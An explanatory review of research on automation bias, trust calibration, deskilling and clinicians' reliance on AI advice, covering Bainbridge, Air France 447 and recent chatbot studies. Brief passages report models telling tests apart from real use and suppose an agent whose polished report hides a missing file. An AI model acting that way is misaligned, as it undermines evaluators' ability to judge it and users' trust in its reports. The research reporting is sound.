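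A small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant error, which they could learn to work around. Trust also depended heavily on the worst behaviour operators had seen from the aid. Some studies found that trust dropped steeply once reliability fell below a certain level, but their estimates of that level ranged from 60 to 90 per cent.

Trust can also fail to recover fully. An operator who takes over a pump by hand no longer sees how the controller performs, so may not learn that it has improved. First impressions also have lasting effects, as people trusted automation less when it started out unreliable and then improved than when it started well and got worse.

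More recent experiments have followed these adjustments over time. Schuler describes a 2022 study by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an aid whose accuracy switched between 55 and 95 per cent. People's use of the aid rose slowly when it started out poor and then improved, but fell more sharply when it started out good and then got worse. In a follow-up study the next year, people at first used an aid too little and adjusted slowly. In Schuler's own research, people who were told how often the aid's signals were correct adjusted only slightly faster than people who were not.

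These results mostly concern errors that people could see, often because the experiment told them the right answer. At work, people may learn the outcome much later or not at all. Errors that nobody notices do not lower trust, as with the missed gauge faults in the flight simulation. In the example where accuracy falls to 60 per cent, suppose the person learns only of the 30 per cent of errors that they correct. They would notice 12 of the 40 errors in every 100 cases, so the aid would seem to be right 88 per cent of the time. Because this is better than their own 85 per cent, they would have no apparent reason to stop following it.

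## How greater automation affects awareness, skill and recovery from failure

Ignoring an aid that has become unreliable helps only if the person can still do the work well alone. Months of relying on the aid may have weakened that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. It deals mainly with industrial plants that run continuously and takes some examples from flight decks.

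### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever can be specified in advance and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Suppose a plant has 200 faults a year, and operators deal with all of them by hand. A new control system then handles 198 of them. The operators now deal with a fault about once every six months, and the two left to them are probably among the hardest. They also no longer get the practice that the other 198 gave them.

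Long periods of monitoring erode several things an operator needs to take over, including manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swings above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, the operator has to work out whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. The plant probably also needs unusual actions, since something has already gone wrong.

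Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they will not understand or remember much of it from classroom teaching alone. The supervisors of the early 1980s had often controlled their plants by hand before they were automated. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills these supervisors had gained, which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a plant might run well for years before its managers discovered that its newer operators lacked those skills.

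An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately can't do this.

An operator monitoring a computer cannot check each of its decisions in real time, because the computer can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible.

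The remedies have limits too. Operators could control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Even a skilled operator is too slow if a failure can become serious within seconds. For such failures, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, or not building the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

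Bainbridge applied part of this argument to decision aids. People who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in working them out. The paper combines other researchers' findings with reasoning and does not measure how quickly these abilities decline. It also covers loss of awareness and loss of skill, which need different remedies. An operator who has lost track of the situation can recover with time and good displays, while one who has lost the skill to deal with it needs practice.

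### From showing information to recommending an action

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through an automatic pump. The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage.

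Researchers use the term *degree of automation* for the combined amount of automation across stages. One aid has a higher degree than another if it does more at the same stage or also covers a later one. Some pairs have no clear order. For example, it is unclear whether a fully automatic diagnosis is more automated than a doctor's diagnosis followed by a computer's list of possible treatments.

When automation goes beyond analysis and chooses an action, it changes what the person has to think about. A doctor who sees only a diagnosis must still think of possible treatments and consider how each would suit the patient, while one who sees a recommended treatment can just ask whether it seems reasonable. The pilots who sketched their own routes had to examine each leg near the storm, but those who received a finished route could skip this.

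Choosing an action keeps a person informed about the situation, and people tend to remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. If the aid stops working, a doctor who has been choosing treatments should therefore have a better idea of what to do next.

### Slower decisions after the aid fails

*Situation awareness* is a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot with good situation awareness knows the aircraft's altitude, whether it is safe, and where the aircraft will be in a few minutes. Researchers often measure situation awareness by stopping a simulation and asking participants about its current state.

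Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether automation reduces this awareness. People did a navigation task with an expert system, which took over more of the decision in some conditions than in others. Then the system failed and they had to decide for themselves. People with lower awareness took longer to decide, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control they had kept.

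The participants had no second task, so this result differs from the experiments on missed gauge faults, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. If they were right, a person can read everything on the screen and still understand it less well than someone who has to use it to make a decision.

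Low awareness was correlated with slow decisions, but this does not establish that one caused the other. A slow decision can also be a good one. The delay would matter little in planning a car journey but could be disastrous in a cockpit.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Researchers call the expected trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while it works and make matters worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which much the same team tested this idea on 18 studies. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

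Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and again by results, treating conditions as tied if their results did not differ significantly. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that there was no consistent relationship.

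| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit during normal operation is the firmest result. The workload trend was not statistically significant, and two studies found that workload increased with automation. Awareness declined in five studies, showed no change in four and improved in two. The average effect on awareness was barely significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

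The awareness measure is also partly indirect. Some studies questioned participants about the situation, but the meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness too. The correlation may therefore partly reflect misjudgement by people who understood the situation.

The most influential finding comes from six of the studies, in which automation only gathered or analysed information in some conditions and also helped to select an action in others. In these six, the correlation between degree of automation and performance rose to +0.68 during normal operation and was −0.90 after a breakdown. The team concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern.

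The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. The published correlations for the individual studies indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Manzey and the same two colleagues ran both, one of which was the spacecraft life-support experiment. In the other seven studies that measured recovery, the average correlation was about −0.17. There is good reason to expect a sharp change at this step, but the evidence comes largely from one laboratory.

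Ranks also do not show how much performance changed. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute count the same if both are statistically significant, and a large effect counts as zero if the study was too small to detect it. Designers therefore cannot use the meta-analysis to judge whether the gain in normal operation is worth the loss when automation fails. The meta-analysis found that the trade-off seemed to increase gradually, which is evidence against the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best.

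### A different result in a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 studies used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full control room simulator. Eight crews used a computer system that guided them through operating procedures. They used four versions of it, ranging from fully manual to highly automated.

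In each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system and one valve stuck open. The stuck valve mattered again after a further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown, and the crew needed to close another valve to isolate it. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, but their workload and how well they dealt with the failure did not change significantly.

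Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The first was that the valve failed but the computer system did not. The lumberjack effect concerns the loss of the aid, and it would not be surprising if a working aid helped a crew deal with a broken valve. However, the automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crews had to manage part of the problem without it. The experiment tested an aid that reached the limit of what it could handle, which happens often in practice, but not one that gave wrong advice.

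They also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is strong because operators could have learned which readings are important in general training, and they gave their ratings only after the events were over.

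The remaining objections were that the study had too few crews (eight) to detect a difference, did not measure routine performance, and gave too little weight to the operators' opinions. The operators had reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased, which the lumberjack effect predicts.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they still doubted whether the effect applies to complex work. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found that automation did not significantly affect response time or task performance. The added data partly answer the objection about numbers, but not the one about awareness, which concerns what the questionnaire measures.

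Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, another realistic study, partly supports both sides. It reports that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, both in normal operation and during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, but a middle level provided much of the benefit and might cost less.

The nuclear study is good evidence that the trade-off is not universal. Trained crews with clear procedures may stay aware of a process that a student working alone would lose track of. The study is weaker evidence that professionals are safe from the effect, because it did not include the kind of failure most likely to cause it.

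### Four minutes over the Atlantic

In July 2012 the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report on the Air France flight 447 accident. The flight had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. At about two the next morning, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge of the Airbus A330, which was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet.

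Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent airspeed readings, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One co-pilot took the controls and soon raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed as it did.

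The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls kept raising it. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

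The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed readings agreed again after about a minute. By then the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly normally. Bainbridge had written that an operator who must act quickly after taking over can use only minimal information, and these pilots had to control the aircraft while working out what had failed. The captain had even less information, because he had missed the start of the failure and the co-pilots could not explain it.

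Several features of the cockpit made the diagnosis harder. The pilots got no clear message that the computers had found conflicting speeds. The flight director, which displays bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back showing a slight climb. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow it. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat the readings as valid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to trigger the warning.

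Automation was only one of the causes of the accident. The disconnection was a response to a real fault in the probes, and the pilots knew about it at once, so they did not miss the failure through complacency. The aviation industry already knew that the probes could ice up, and Air France had fitted new ones to the first of its aircraft the day before flight 447 took off. The BEA also blamed poor coordination between the pilots, the effect of surprise and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

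The accident is also weak evidence that automation had worn away the pilots' skills, because they may never have had the skills they needed. The co-pilot in the left seat had 6,547 flying hours, 4,479 of them on this type of aircraft. But neither co-pilot had received any in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Years of cruising on autopilot would not have taught them these skills.

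### Losing a skill and never learning it

Researchers can distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a momentary loss of awareness by giving people time to understand the situation and then testing them without the aid. If they still do worse than before they started using it, a sudden handover cannot be the reason. Aviation authorities have long suspected such a loss of skill. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a paper by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, lists the loss of manual flying skills among crews of highly automated aircraft as a conclusion separate from poor monitoring.

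Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a similar loss in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the video. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

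The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the result would be worrying if the software caused it.

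Other changes could have contributed. The doctors also did 734 examinations with the software in the second period, which raised the total from 795 to 1,382, and a busier doctor may look less carefully. The detection rate with the software was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the unaided rate in the first period. Since such software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, the patients or working conditions may have changed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out every difference between them.

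The cause might also be less permanent than a loss of skill. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen may have searched less actively when the marks were absent. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas a doctor who had lost the ability to recognise a subtle growth would need practice. The study did not follow the doctors through a long period without the software, so its results fit either explanation.

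*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, examined whether people acquire a skill in the first place. The participants were 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not a particular library, a collection of ready-made code for other programs to use. All completed short tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

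Programmers who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. The assistant users finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn how a system works by acting on it and seeing what happens.

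Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. But the programmers took the quiz right after a single session, so the scores do not show what either group would remember a month later or how regular use of an assistant affects an established skill. The loss may matter less if programmers can always use an assistant, but it matters more if their job is to check the assistant's code, which requires debugging skill.

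The programmers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who let it write most of the code generally scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it scored 65 per cent or more. These groups were small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

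## What happens when the aid is a learned model or a chatbot

The assistant in the programming experiment was a chatbot running on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text and code from an enormous number of examples. The route planner and the cockpit warnings followed rules that engineers had written. Developers of a learned model choose the examples and the training method instead of writing rules, then test the model to find out what it can do. Much recent software for reading medical images is also trained on examples.

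The classic experiments used the older kind of aid, or a simulated one that failed on a schedule. Researchers have since run similar experiments with learned models, often with doctors as participants. The results broadly match the earlier ones, but learned models' errors are harder to anticipate.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

The route planner's main weakness was that it treated the weather forecast as certain. A pilot who knew this could have been careful around unstable storms. The developers of a learned model often cannot give such a warning, because they do not know where its limits are. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), which reports experiments with 80 novice and experienced physicians, describes AI-based systems as less transparent than rule-based ones, with less predictable errors.

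A learned model tends to do best on cases like those it learned from, and it can lose accuracy on unfamiliar ones without any warning on the screen. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used images from one collection of breast cancers to train a program to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They then ran it on 20 images from three collections, one of them of bowel cancers. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest, while showing a percentage for every image. The screen also marked the cells it had detected, so a pathologist could check for mistakes, but had to examine each image to do so.

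Hospitals can use a weak model for some time without noticing that it is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed the problem, but in an independent test the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

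Chatbots can also make a wrong answer sound as good as a right one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked a chatbot about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, that they expected little had been written about online. The chatbot answered anyway and was almost always wrong. An expert system with a missing rule could also return an answer in its usual format, but could not write a new, plausible explanation for it.

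How hard a task looks is a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues had a similar experience when they planned to use two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to help sort participants' responses into answers and refusals. Both models were unreliable at this, although two of the researchers sorted the responses by hand and agreed with each other almost every time.

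Developers can test for such weaknesses, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Good test results may therefore be less reliable evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

A user who leaves a model to carry out a long task alone may also depend on it to report what went wrong. If the model cannot find a file it needs and its finished-looking report does not mention this, the user may assume that all is well, much as a radiologist may when the aid puts no mark on a mammogram.

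### When a better model makes the pair worse

People can work well with a fallible aid if they learn where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), before chatbots were in common use. Online workers did a simple simulated task in which they could accept an AI's recommendation or do the work themselves. They learned from the results when to trust the AI. They did better when the conditions for failure were simple to describe, and when the AI failed every time those conditions held.

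Such knowledge goes out of date when the model changes. In a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the same researchers found that a more accurate model can make the person and the AI less accurate together. In an invented example, a model gets 90 of 100 cases right, and all ten of its errors involve one unusual type of case. Its user has learned to handle those ten cases alone and gets eight of them right, so the pair gets 98 right. After an update, the model gets 95 cases right, including all ten unusual ones, but makes five new errors on the ordinary ones. If the user still handles the unusual cases alone and relies on the model for the rest, the pair gets 8 of the unusual cases and 85 of the ordinary ones right, a total of 93, which is five fewer than before the update.

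Bansal and colleagues measured this risk as *compatibility*, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 85 out of 90, or 94 per cent. They proposed training new models to avoid errors on cases the old model got right, which can reduce overall accuracy.

Chatbot users have a harder job than those online workers. They can ask about almost anything, so they rarely see the same kind of case often enough to learn a pattern. The company can also change the model without changing the page. What users learn about one model may be wrong for another. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

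### Doctors with wrong suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

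Nobody in this experiment graded the images without a suggestion, so the 37-point gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the very experienced readers would have scored 70 per cent on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their score by 12 points and wrong ones lowered it by 25. The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influenced even experts, but not how much the wrong ones lowered their scores.

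A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from this bias. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

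Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given errors in three of the six cases. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The error-free group also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

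The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without the chatbot, so part of the gap could come from the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice.

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the program's estimates on the screen. On average, their estimates were about 14.4 percentage points from the true value without the program and about 12.0 with it.

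The researchers also counted how often the program changed a judgement that could matter for a patient. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or 7 per cent, a pathologist who had been right without the program moved to the wrong side when the program's estimate was also on that side. In 29 assessments, a pathologist who had been wrong moved to the right side. The program made the estimates more accurate on average, but slightly more of these changes were for the worse than for the better.

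The program did not necessarily cause all of these changes. Estimates of this kind vary, so some might have crossed the line on a second reading anyway. The researchers had no one judge the images twice without the program, which would have shown how often this happens.

They also calculated how much weight the pathologists gave to the program. In their statistical model, the final estimate rose by 0.55 points for each extra point in the pathologist's own earlier estimate, and by 0.44 for each extra point in the program's. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the pathologists' estimates moved closer to the program's. But people should give roughly equal weight to their own judgement and to independent advice that is about as good, and doing so here reduced the average error. The program's influence even when its estimates were poor is a better sign of a problem. Its weight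 also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when pathologists had only ten seconds per image, although the number of overturned judgements stayed the same.

### Separating shared mistakes from copied ones

When a doctor and a model make the same mistake, the doctor may have copied the model, or both may have reached the same wrong answer independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often each happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the doctor could not see.

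When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not. On these figures, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect overreliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 13 doctors is a small group.

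The assistant helped overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. The comparison favoured the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.

A doctor is a useful check on a model only on cases the doctor would get right alone, and these results suggest that the same cases are often difficult for both.

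Experience gives some protection. In the pathology study, the most experienced participants relied on the program less. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. If so, a chatbot's fluency does the most harm to less experienced users.

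### Learning from how patients do

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians a chance to notice bad AI advice by seeing how their patients did. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

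The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The labels still affected whom the physicians treated, and the physicians struggled to learn from the results that both groups responded equally well. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, but the physicians again trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

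Acting on a wrong label can produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 10 of the 30 others. On average, 18.5 of the first group will recover (25 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2), compared with 11 of the second (10 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2). More of the first group recover only because the label led the physician to treat more of them, but the label appears to have predicted who would do well. To discover this, the physician has to compare treated patients across the two groups.

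Sixty patients also provide little evidence. Even if a physician treated all of them, the recovery rates of the two groups would differ by more than 12 percentage points about a third of the time by chance. A physician who began with good reason to trust the AI could sensibly keep some of that trust. The physicians also could not use their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented. The experiments are therefore better evidence that it takes a long time to learn from outcomes that a label is wrong than that physicians reason badly. Physicians would probably learn even more slowly from real outcomes, which arrive late and have many causes.

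### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Most experiments on advice count right and wrong decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues also measured how often people declined to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked the six film questions and told people they could skip any of them. Only some participants could consult the chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot would get them wrong. In all but the first experiment, they used recorded answers so that everyone who asked the chatbot received a wrong one.

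The table gives the percentage of questions that participants declined to answer. In the conditions with money, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
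| 3: reminders about the money | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

With no money at stake, people without the chatbot answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2 per cent correctly, so some people must have given up an answer they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

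Financial incentives changed people's behaviour only slightly. With reminders before every question, participants asked the chatbot for an average of 4.5 of the six answers instead of 5.3, declined to answer somewhat more often, and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. They still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, the average participant with the chatbot would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it.

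Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was wrong. But the participants did not know that. They may have used chatbots that were usually right, and nobody told them during the experiment that they were getting answers wrong. A person who half remembers a blue turtle, and who expects the chatbot to be right nine times in ten, has good reason to accept its answer, even though the experiment's design makes doing so harmful. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce admissions of ignorance as much.

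The fourth experiment's result is similar to one from the route planner study, where pilots who asked for a route chose the poor eastern one almost as often as pilots who received it automatically. In Marcoccia's experiments too, people who got advice without asking behaved much like people who could choose whether to ask. Most of those with a choice asked, so the two conditions differed less in practice than their descriptions suggest.

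### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the chatbot's accuracy from question to question across seven reasoning problems that tend to produce a quick but wrong answer. In a similar problem, a notebook and a pen cost 11 dollars together, and the notebook costs 10 dollars more than the pen. Many people think the pen costs 1 dollar, but it costs 50 cents.

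In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could freely consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly.

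They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The 80 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term resembles automation bias, but they intend it to describe a broader dependence. Even so, people in their data who had access to the chatbot got about 51 per cent of the problems right, five points more than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If people responded the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, access to it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than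 about 36 per cent of the time.

Confidence was a less useful guide. People with access to the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77 per cent, compared with 65), and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence after each problem, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

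That experiment also tested rewards combined with feedback. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in a group without rewards or feedback. On the problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, they scored 45.5 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent in the other group.

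People in both groups also did one problem without the chatbot. 64 per cent of the rewarded group got it right, compared with 42 per cent of the other group. With wrong advice, accuracy was about 19 points lower than this in the rewarded group and 12 points lower in the other. Rewards and feedback made people better at the problems generally, and they rejected more bad advice, but the drop in accuracy with wrong advice was not clearly smaller. This comparison is rough because each person did only one problem alone.

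### Good advice that people did not use

Goh, Gallo and colleagues found the opposite problem in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases adapted from real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, their final diagnoses and their proposed next steps.

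The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would apparently have scored much higher by handing in its answers. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose record survived had used it, so the small difference can't be explained by physicians ignoring it altogether.

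This looks like underuse, as with the people searching blurred images, who would have scored higher by following their cues. But the physicians may not have seen the answers that scored 92 per cent. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance and gave it the full text of each case, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a chatbot at most once before. Some may have asked narrow questions and received less useful replies. If so, teaching physicians how to question the chatbot might help more than encouraging them to trust it.

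The physicians working without GPT-4 were also better equipped than those in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, because they could consult medical references. This may help explain why only one of the studies found a clear benefit from AI.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial in this group in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not.

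Tao and colleagues checked whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments as their own. They trained a classifier to tell whether a note came from a doctor who had received a report, and it did about as well as guessing. They found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments.

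The comparison of notes is good evidence against wholesale copying, which would probably have left traces of the chatbot's style or habits. It is much weaker evidence about rare errors. The doctors' diagnoses agreed with the reports in about two-thirds of cases, and the doctors clearly disagreed with them in only 3 to 6 per cent across the areas compared. In most of the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare. If a wrong report had misled a doctor once in 100 consultations, a comparison of all the notes would be unlikely to detect it. Unlike the laboratory experiments, the trial included no planted errors to test who would catch them.

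Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Blinded reviewers rated the reports better than the doctors' own notes when the two agreed or the notes were blank. If the reports were that good, doctors may have missed some of their value, since the reports had no visible effect on the notes.

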